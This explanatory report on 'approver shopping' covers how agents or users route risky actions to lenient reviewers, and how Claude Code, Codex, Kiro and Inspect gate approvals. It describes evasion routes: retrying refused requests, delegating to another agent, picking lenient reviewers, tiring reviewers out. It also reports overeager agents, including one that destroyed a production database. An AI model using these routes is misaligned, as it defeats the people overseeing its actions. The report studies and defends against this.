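# Approver shopping: what happens when AI agents or their users can choose who reviews a risky request

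## What is approver shopping?

Approver shopping means taking a request for permission to the reviewer most likely to approve it, instead of the one best placed to judge it. For example, an employee might take every expense claim to the manager who signs without looking. AI agents can do this too. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and uses online services on someone's behalf. Many agents must get permission before a risky action, and often the agent or its user has some say in who gives it.

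An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must stop until someone decides whether it may proceed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts these gates before irreversible actions like sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how a gate works in a design for company software. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of the exact action, sends a request to the approvers designated by that tool's policy, and suspends that piece of work. If the request is approved, the work resumes from the snapshot, so the action cannot change while it waits. If it is refused, the agent receives the refusal and the reviewer's reasons. Gates of some kind are now common. A survey of agent security, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found them in 15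 production systems.

The *requester* is the agent or user who wants permission for an action, and the *reviewer* is the person or AI model that approves or refuses it. *Routing* is the rule or choice that determines which reviewer gets the request. In the design above, a company policy does the routing, so the requester has little choice of reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a feature of its coding agent in which a model checks risky commands in place of a person. The requester and reviewer can also be the same person. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends one mechanism in which the user of an application is also the approver and another in which other people review.

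This report uses one example throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a company's customer records. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of a database. This one deletes the rows of every customer who has not logged in for two years from the production database, the live one that the business runs on. Three people have the authority to approve the migration. The database owner knows that the billing system still reads some of those rows. The on-call engineer handles urgent faults at any hour and has a general knowledge of the company's systems. The project manager wants the release out by Friday and does not read database code.

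One entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour concerns a real agent that attempted migrations against a production database. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a worse case, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

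University of Florida's *Who should be an approver*, a page of guidance on the university's own financial transactions, gives a test that can also be applied to the migration: the approver should know the rules for that type of transaction, should not report to the person who initiates it, and should be able to refuse without fear of reprisal. The project manager fails because they lack the knowledge. The database owner passes, unless they report to the developer. But sending the request to someone else is not automatically shopping. If the table is filling the disk at three in the morning and the owner is asleep, the on-call engineer may be the right person to ask.

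### Older ideas and a missing term

The idea of approver shopping draws on three older ones. In forum shopping, a litigant chooses the court that looks most favourable. US rules on jurisdiction and venue sometimes limit the practice but often leave several courts open (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In regulatory arbitrage, a firm arranges its business to fall under the lightest rules or the most permissive regulator available. Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces this rule to long before computers. The rule prevents self-approval but does not by itself settle who picks the second person, which makes approver shopping possible.

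"Approver shopping" is not an established term in AI research. Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no use of it. The closest existing term comes from *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) and refers to a different problem, in which the record of an approval correctly names a command but omits further effects that the command sets off. Formal work on oversight has mostly studied a related question. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses whether to act or ask and a human who chooses whether to trust or oversee. The model includes only one human, so the agent cannot choose whom to ask.

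### Lenient reviewers, inattentive reviewers and two different rates

Some reviewers are likely to approve a request because they are lenient, and others because they are inattentive. A lenient reviewer reads and understands the request but approves it where a stricter colleague would refuse, while an inattentive reviewer approves it without reading it. Suppose the on-call engineer sees that the migration deletes old accounts, believes that backups exist, and approves it. This lenient engineer would probably still refuse a script that deleted every account, but the project manager who taps "approve" between meetings without reading would approve both scripts.

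From the requester's side the two look alike, because what a requester sees is mostly the *approval rate*, the share of all requests that a reviewer approves. What matters for safety is the *catch rate*, the share of requests deserving refusal that the reviewer refuses. A little arithmetic shows how loosely the two are connected. Let *q* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Then

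approval rate = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *c*).

If 3 requests in 100 deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer (*c* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 97% of all requests. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random (*c* = *f* = 0.03) also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the bad requests. So a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is lenient or inattentive, because most of the requests may have been fine.

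Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show that. Its better evidence is an experiment in which a research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the post announces that the AI reviewer will become the default. Still, 13.6% is a very low catch rate, and nobody could have inferred it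 from the approval rate.

A reviewer's approval of good requests also doesn't show how it would handle bad ones. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI models as verifiers of evidence files from network-management tasks. Six files were clean, and another 24 were copies with one visible defect each, of four kinds, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. Both models and a simple rule-based checker accepted all six clean files. The checker rejected all 24 flawed files, while both models accepted every one. The comparison favors the checker, because the experimenters had written its rules for exactly those four kinds of defect. But anyone who saw only the results for the clean files would have rated the three reviewers as equals. The result also shows that an AI reviewer can be inattentive even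 when it processes the whole file, in the sense that the defect makes no difference to its verdict.

A low catch rate may also occur because the request left out information the reviewer needed, even though they read it carefully. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart, but badly. Unsafe approvals fell to 32.5% with a chronological log of the relevant facts, and to 24.2% with a display that organised the same facts around consequences. The difference between the log and that display could be chance. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, to 85.8%. For the migration, even the database owner would have to guess if the prompt showed only the script's name. The number of rows and the systems that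 read them would change the decision, provided that the reviewer looks.

### How a requester can influence who decides

A requester can steer a request without planning to, although "shopping" suggests a plan. A developer who has learned that the project manager answers within minutes will tend to ask the project manager. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task will look for a way past it. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user did not intend. The effect on the database is the same whatever the motive. There are five main ways to steer a request.

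The most direct method is **naming the reviewer**. If the request form has a field for the approver, whoever fills it in chooses who reviews the request. That is usually the user, and it is often normal practice. At Google, an intern without approval authority can submit a change once any suitably qualified owner of that code has agreed to it, according to a description of Google's code review on the website of its Abseil project. An agent can fill in the field too. *FABRIC* (2025), a framework that generates artificial scenarios for agents, includes one in which an agent distributes approval requests across a company, picks the approver for each, and may send a rejected request somewhere else. That agent handles other people's requests, but a coding agent with the same power over its own migration could enter the project manager's name.

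**Changing the review mode** is up to the user. This product setting determines whether a person, an AI model or nobody reviews the agent's actions, and many coding tools let the user switch it during a session. If the developer turns review off before the agent reaches the migration, none of the three approvers sees it. Users usually do this because they are tired of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had chosen to let every action through without a prompt, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. An agent could change the mode only by editing its own permission settings, which Anthropic lists among the actions that its AI reviewer should block.

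Either party can **ask again after a refusal**. A refusal is often meant to prompt this. The owner says no, the agent rewrites the migration to archive the rows before deleting them, and the owner looks at the new version. It becomes shopping when the agent or user sends the unchanged script to the on-call engineer, who hasn't heard about the refusal. If the reviewer is an AI, the requester may only need to ask the same one again. Jing had three language models judge the same cases repeatedly, at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable, and the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Suppose a reviewer refuses the migration four times out of five and each attempt is independent. Three attempts then give a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of at least one approval.

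**Passing the task to another agent** is an option mainly for the agent itself. If the coding agent lacks permission to run the migration, it can ask a deployment agent that has permission, or one whose requests go to the on-call engineer instead of the database owner. Security researchers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as an agent with the right permissions accepting a request from one without them as if it were a legitimate instruction, and adds that the pattern can get around many processes that involve no AI. The failure is easy to miss because the original context is not passed on with the task. Anthropic explains that when one agent delegates to another, the second receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. A reviewer watching only the second agent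 cannot tell that the developer never asked for the deletion. Anthropic therefore also runs a check at the moment of delegation, while it is still visible that the agent made the choice.

Last, the agent or the user can shop by **choosing the moment** to send a request. The agent may do this by accident if it works through the night and reaches the migration at three in the morning. Timing can change who reviews the request. AWS advises companies to pass a request to secondary reviewers when the first does not answer in time, or to fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. A migration that arrives during the database owner's holiday may therefore go to a deputy who knows nothing about the billing system. In separate guidance on changes to agents themselves, AWS also allows automatic approval after a timeout if the change is low-risk.

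Timing can also change how well the same person reviews. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The device a reviewer uses may matter too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs an agent's actions, calls one-tap approval on every device fast but "too easy". It lists a safer alternative, in which a notification on a locked phone lets the reviewer refuse a request but not approve it. With one-tap approval, a developer can send the migration to the right reviewer, the database owner, at a bad time, such as when the owner is on a train.

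## Who chooses the reviewer in current agent products?

In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, the user picks a review mode, which determines whether the user, an AI model or nobody reviews the agent's requests. An employer can remove some of these options. Neither product has a mode that sends a request to the person best placed to judge it. If the developer's agent reaches the customer-records migration in one of these tools, the database owner will see the request only if someone forwards it or the company has put a separate control on the database.

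### Claude Code's auto mode

A new Claude Code session uses the review mode specified in the launch command or, failing that, in the settings files. If neither specifies a mode, a built-in default applies. That default used to be Manual mode, in which the user answers a prompt before most shell commands and file edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now default on every plan to auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

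The user can change modes at any point by pressing Shift+Tab. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include a button that approves the command and hands later ones to the AI reviewer. To turn review off altogether, the user has to enable that mode when launching the session and accept a warning the first time. The agent has less control over the mode. Asking Claude in the chat to change it doesn't work, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier version of the documentation. The settings file included with a project's code can't start a session in auto mode or with review off either, so a stranger can't make that choice for users who download their code. Administrators can remove either mode for a whole organisation, but if they only set a different default, people can still switch to auto mode.

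Suppose the developer leaves auto mode on. The agent reads the existing database code and writes the migration script without review, because auto mode allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect such edits later through version control. When the agent tries to run the script against the production database, Claude Code first compares the command with the user's own rules, which can allow certain commands, forbid them or require a prompt. A rule that requires a prompt sends the command to the developer even in auto mode. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one that allows every command starting with "python", but narrow rules still apply. If no rule settles the matter, the command goes to the AI reviewer, which by default blocks production migrations.

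The AI reviewer reads the developer's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's earlier actions, apart from read-only lookups. It does not read the agent's explanations or the output of the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removed the output because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. When the company tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Without them, however, the reviewer has few facts to judge by. If the agent has just found that the billing system reads some of the rows, the reviewer won't know.

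After a block, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule it broke, and may look for another way to do the task. The developer can lift many blocks by writing a message that names the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. "You can run the migration" would probably not be enough, but a message naming the production database and the rows to delete might be. Some blocks stay in place whatever the developer writes. To get past those, the developer has to leave auto mode and answer the permission prompt, so the person who asked for the work still makes the final decision.

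Users can also choose which AI model acts as the reviewer, through a setting in recent versions that replaces the default, Claude Sonnet 5. This setting matters less when the check runs on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic is extending that arrangement to more sessions. Users can also change part of the reviewer's instructions, for example by listing systems it should trust or routine actions it should allow. These options have ordinary uses, since a reviewer without information about a company's systems will block harmless work. But a user who simply found the default reviewer too strict could use the same settings.

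### Codex's Auto-review

In Codex, an agent has to request approval mainly for actions that reach outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets it edit files in the project folder but not use the internet. In the default mode, the user reviews these requests. In a second mode, Auto-review, another Codex agent reviews them. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this mode, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. A third mode, Full Access, removes both those limits and the need for approval.

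In the ChatGPT desktop app, the mode in which the user approves requests always appears in the menu. According to OpenAI's page on permission modes, the other two appear only after the user turns them on in the settings, and an organisation can disable modes.

Under the default settings, the migration would probably trigger a request, because the script needs a network connection to the production database. If the developer had already given the sandbox access to that database, the script could run without review, because Codex's reviewer never receives an action that the sandbox already permits. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, has a rule specifically about production migrations.

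Codex's reviewer sees more than Claude Code's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions with their output, and the exact request. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. This reviewer could learn from an earlier database query that the billing system needs the rows. It would also read any reason the agent had given the user for deleting them, which is the kind of text Anthropic withholds from its reviewer.

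*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate agent. The main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval gate as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The paper illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In the default mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user.

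As in Claude Code, the user has some control over the reviewer's standards. A user can replace the reviewer's written policy with their own in a local settings file, but a policy set by the organisation takes precedence.

### What happens after repeated refusals

An agent that gets several refusals in a row may be stuck on a false alarm, or it may be trying variations of a request until one is approved. Both products limit repeated refusals, but they differ in what happens when an agent reaches the limit.

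In Claude Code, auto mode pauses after the AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the user gets permission prompts again. Users can't change these limits. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Switching from the AI reviewer to the user is often sensible, since the user knows things that the AI never reads. But the user may also have wanted the action in the first place, and users approve nearly all the prompts they get.

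In Anthropic's original design, Claude Code ended the run if it reached the limit and no user was present to take over. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but Claude keeps working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long overnight job, but the limit also no longer stops further attempts. Each attempt still goes to the AI reviewer, and repeated attempts may eventually get an approval, although a reviewer that objects to a deletion will tend to object to it again.

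When Claude Code tries to delete something like the user's home folder, it shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

Codex stops the agent instead of changing the reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, it aborts the current turn, meaning the agent's work since the user's last message, after three consecutive refusals or ten within the last 50 reviews. The page is undated, so the numbers may have changed. The longer count also works differently from Claude Code's. An agent refused once in every ten reviews, evenly spaced, would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty after 200 reviews but would never reach Codex's limit of ten, because any 50 reviews would contain only five refusals.

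After a denial, Codex also tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The user can then pick a denied action from a list and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code has a similar list of blocked actions that the user can approve for a retry. Codex's extra review means that a user's approval doesn't automatically cancel the first reviewer's objection, at least while the user stays in Auto-review.

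Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can send a blocked request to a second reviewer, but it includes the first reviewer's objection. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an optional AI reviewer that approves actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it can't decide. If three consecutive steps each contain a blocked action, Kiro returns the decision to the user and gives the reason for the block. In the migration case, the developer would at least learn what the AI reviewer had objected to before deciding.

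### What users choose

Many users choose less review when they can. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written their own allow-rules for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad.

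These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The 62% combines people who turned off every check with people who once clicked a button to stop a repeated question. The 25% counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, working without checks is acceptable because the agent can't damage the host system. The data were also collected before auto mode became the default, when the main alternative to bypassing checks was to keep answering prompts.

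Kiro's figures show a similar pattern. In a one-week sample of interactive terminal sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the agent's tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Users started 13.4% of sessions with `trust-all-tools`, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. That is about half of Anthropic's share, but the products and their users may differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

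Trębacz and colleagues write that people leave Codex's default mode because the agent has to wait for permission even for mundane network calls and simple scripts, which frustrates users and often makes long background sessions impossible. Some switch to Full Access, and some write rules that are too permissive. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". Others stay in the default mode but approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. Giri and Raina similarly report that a prompt before each test run and each edit made sense on its own, but the interruptions added up until many users turned approvals off.

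All three companies published these accounts while promoting an AI reviewer, so they had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The explanation is still plausible, partly because people who turn off prompts don't seem indifferent to what the agent does. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review.

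Users can therefore remove a reviewer for convenience, without meaning to avoid review. Suppose a developer allowed all Python commands in March because the agent kept stopping to ask whether it could run the tests. In June the agent writes the migration as a Python script. In Manual mode the rule applies, and the script runs without a prompt. The developer can't have been trying to hide the migration, which did not exist when they wrote the rule. A developer who turned off review just after the AI reviewer had blocked the migration would more likely be approver shopping. The published figures cover starting modes, rules and clicks, and don't separate these two cases. OpenAI says it monitors how often users override its reviewer, which is closer to the right measure, but Trębacz and colleagues give no number.

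### Letting the agent look up a reviewer, or fixing one in advance

Coding tools mostly ask their user for approval, but an agent that works across a company has to find a reviewer. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each person has a "Human Card" in a shared registry. The card lists the person's role, skills, contact details and current availability. When the agent needs permission for a critical action, such as deleting a database, it searches the registry for an available person with a suitable skill tag, sends them a request and waits. In the paper's demonstration, an agent repairing a failing service searches for an available person tagged "kubernetes", the name of a system for running software across many machines. The registry returns Bob, a senior reliability engineer, who later approves a restart of the production system.

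This is better than posting in a general channel and hoping the right person notices. But the demonstration describes only one match, and the protocol gives no rule for choosing among several. The result also depends on the search term. For the migration, a search for "billing" might find the database owner, while a search for "approver" could find the project manager, if their card has that tag. Requiring availability favours whoever is free, which may correctly be the on-call engineer at three in the morning but may just be the least busy person on an ordinary afternoon. The agent also writes the summary that the reviewer reads. An agent could use any of these steps to steer a request without breaking the protocol.

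In Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, whoever sets up the test chooses the reviewers. They write a policy file that lists the reviewers and the tools each one covers, as UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains. The policy might send all shell commands to a person and approve everything else automatically. The rules can also depend on the details of an action, for example by requiring a person's approval for mouse clicks but not for other uses of the same computer-control tool. Inspect refuses any action that the policy doesn't cover. A reviewer can approve an action, modify it, refuse it, end the test or pass the decision to the next reviewer on the list. Only a reviewer can pass the decision on, so an agent can't take a refused request to the next reviewer. The agent can propose the action again, but for external agents connected to Inspect, three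 rejected responses in a row end that test run.

How well a policy file works depends on how it categorizes tools. If it sends shell commands to a person but automatically approves another tool that can change the database, the agent can run a database migration without that person seeing it. Inspect's built-in human reviewer is whoever is at the terminal, so sending database changes to the database owner would require building a custom reviewer, which Inspect allows.

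*PR Routing & Approval*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes an agent that assigns reviewers to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. On GitHub, the agent picks someone only if the project's ownership file lists them for a changed file or they have recently changed that file themselves. This would often lead to the right expert. But a new migration script has no history, so the agent would pick the database owner only if the ownership file covered the script's folder. When nobody qualifies, the agent requests no reviewers.

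The agent always accepts a reviewer named in its custom instructions, which is the only exception to the need for evidence. On Cursor's Enterprise plans, only administrators can edit those instructions, but on Team plans every member can. A developer on a Team plan could therefore name the project manager as reviewer, unless the project has a policy file with a different rule.

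## How much does the decision depend on who reviews?

Suppose the database migration would break the billing system and should be refused. Suppose also that the database owner would approve it with probability 0.1, the on-call engineer with probability 0.2 and the project manager with probability 0.5. With these invented numbers, we can compare three ways of routing the request.

If the company picks one of the three reviewers at random, the probability of approval is the average of their individual approval probabilities, about 0.27. If the developer can choose and knows who is lenient, the probability is the highest of the three, 0.50. If the developer can ask one reviewer after another until one approves, only refusals from all three will stop the migration. If the reviewers decide independently, the probability of three refusals is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the probability of approval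 is 0.64.

For *n* reviewers who would approve a dangerous request with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the probability of approval is:

- with random routing, (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*
- with free choice, the largest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ
- with everyone asked in turn, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), if the reviewers are independent

Asking everyone gives the developer the best chance of approval, and it doesn't require knowing who is lenient. Even when every reviewer is strict, the developer is likely to get an approval by asking enough of them. With ten reviewers as careful as the database owner, the probability that at least one approves the migration is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

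### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Reviewers are rarely independent. If the approval prompt doesn't mention the billing system, all three people may miss the problem. In the extreme case, the project manager would approve every dangerous request that either colleague would approve, so asking the colleagues adds nothing, and the probability that at least one of them approves falls from 0.64 to 0.50. If instead no two reviewers would ever approve the same dangerous request, perhaps because each knows a different system, the three probabilities add up to 0.80. Shared mistakes seem more likely, since the reviewers read the same prompt.

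AI reviewers share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly for whether one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, that makes the nine models equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

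In Kohli's counts, all nine models were right about 290 pairs, so a requester who asked every model could have found a wrong answer for the other 71%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the share would have been about 97%. The least accurate model alone was wrong 36% of the time, so the correlation reduced the gain from asking all nine, but most of it remained. Judging sentences is only loosely similar to judging commands, and the numbers for real approvals could be quite different.

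Shared mistakes also weaken the opposite rule, which requires every reviewer to approve. In the migration example, the probability of three approvals is 0.01 if the reviewers are independent, but 0.10 if the lenient ones approve everything the strict ones do. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A second AI reviewer from the same company may therefore add less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

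### One person and one AI reviewer

The best data on choosing between a human and an AI reviewer come from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, which gave each of its 1,053 testers one harmless request made to look dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these requests, and the AI reviewer blocked 937. The AI blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the AI would have allowed, so both refused 137 and neither refused 110.

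These counts are enough to work out how many of the 1,053 commands each routing rule would have stopped.

| Routing rule | Commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 943 | 89.6% |
| AI reviewer alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| One of the two, drawn at random | 540 on average | 51.3% |
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Either approval is enough | 137 | 13.0% |

The same two reviewers stop nine in ten commands under one rule and about one in eight under another. Requiring both to approve stops barely more commands than the AI alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI missed. The calculation assumes that both reviewers would behave the same way under any rule. It may therefore overstate how well requiring both approvals works, since people might pay even less attention if they know that an AI is also checking.

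The testers didn't know which behaviour was under test, but the setting was artificial and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the AI refused, so the experiment compares only their catch rates. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or that about a seventh of them were vigilant and the rest noticed nothing. The difference matters for approver shopping because a requester gains nothing by choosing among reviewers who are equally likely to notice a dangerous command.

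People can do much better than 13.6%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests. But half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and they made only 12 decisions each, with a median time of about 16 seconds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use of a coding agent. The database's owner might do better than either group at reviewing its migration.

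Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own review mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

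### When a refused request passes to a person

Some products hand the decision to the user after the AI reviewer has refused repeatedly. A request that gets that far can run if either the AI or the user approves it. If this rule had applied to every command in Anthropic's experiment, it would have stopped 137, six fewer than the testers alone. The AI refused 937 commands, but the testers approved 800 of those and refused the other 137 themselves, so the AI's refusals would not have stopped any additional commands.

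The real products should do better than this. Most blocked actions never reach the user, because the agent finds another way first. Users may also look more carefully when a session has stopped after three refusals than when they see another routine prompt, especially if they learn why the AI objected, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that. Fewer prompts alone would probably not be enough, since testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

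A second experiment comes closer to a handover from one reviewer to another. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, an AI reviewer let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

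The AI reviewer picked out all seven actions that mattered, but the people who received its selection approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. So a shorter list of more suspicious requests did not make people stricter. However, the prompts described each action in the same neutral way to both groups, and a warning from the AI might have changed the result. Some of the actions were also fairly innocent. In the group with the AI reviewer, 84% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 30% approved the public post.

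In a third group, participants first wrote standing rules for things like spending money or deleting files. Most chose "ask me", and they then approved 66.8% of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Part of this gap may come from who saw the prompts, since participants who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it. Yan also assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising. Still, each of the seven actions had its highest approval rate in this group, which suggests that how a request reaches a person can affect the answer.

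### Tired reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as they saw more prompts, while the AI reviewer's stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them. A requester who waited for a tired reviewer would raise the chance of approval from about 83% to 95%. Switching from the AI reviewer to a person would raise it much more, from 11% to 86%.

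Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether sending fewer requests to a tiring reviewer could make a system safer. In the part of the study that was measured rather than simulated, three language models playing reviewers sorted 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was κ = 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only weak evidence about human reviewers, but the results do show how much an AI reviewer's instructions can matter. The model playing a pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the one playing a cautious reviewer called only 45 safe.

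In the simulated part, an AI model scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to a person. Turan assumes that this person makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called their capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the person lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Beyond that point, the extra reviews make the person more likely to miss dangerous actions.

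Turan says this peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, which supports the direction of the curve. But they started at 17%, not the 100% Turan assumes, so the best number of requests for real reviewers is still unknown.

In the same simulation, a requester can tire out the reviewer on purpose. If 50 harmless actions come before a malicious one and the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer still catches it. A coding agent that asks permission for every test run could similarly tire out the reviewer unintentionally before it asks to run the migration.

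### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's 89% is one of several published results for AI reviewers. The table also includes *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of Claude Code's reviewer.

| Published | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
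| By April 2026 | Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | as above |
| April 2026 | Ji and colleagues: 160 reviewed actions from ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| April 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overeager actions in Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| April 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic attacks through text the agent reads | 0.7% | as above |
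| August 2026 | Anthropic: commands from the tester experiment | 11% | not reported |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% | not reported |

Most of the spread comes from the test cases. Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scope or the risk was not. They attribute the gap between their 70.3% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to this difference in test cases. Their miss rate rises to 81.0% when it includes file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never sees. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer misses 9.8%, mostly cases they consider less serious. Both companies also update their reviewers, so results from April may not describe the current ones.

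An instruction to "tidy up the customer records" is ambiguous in this way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

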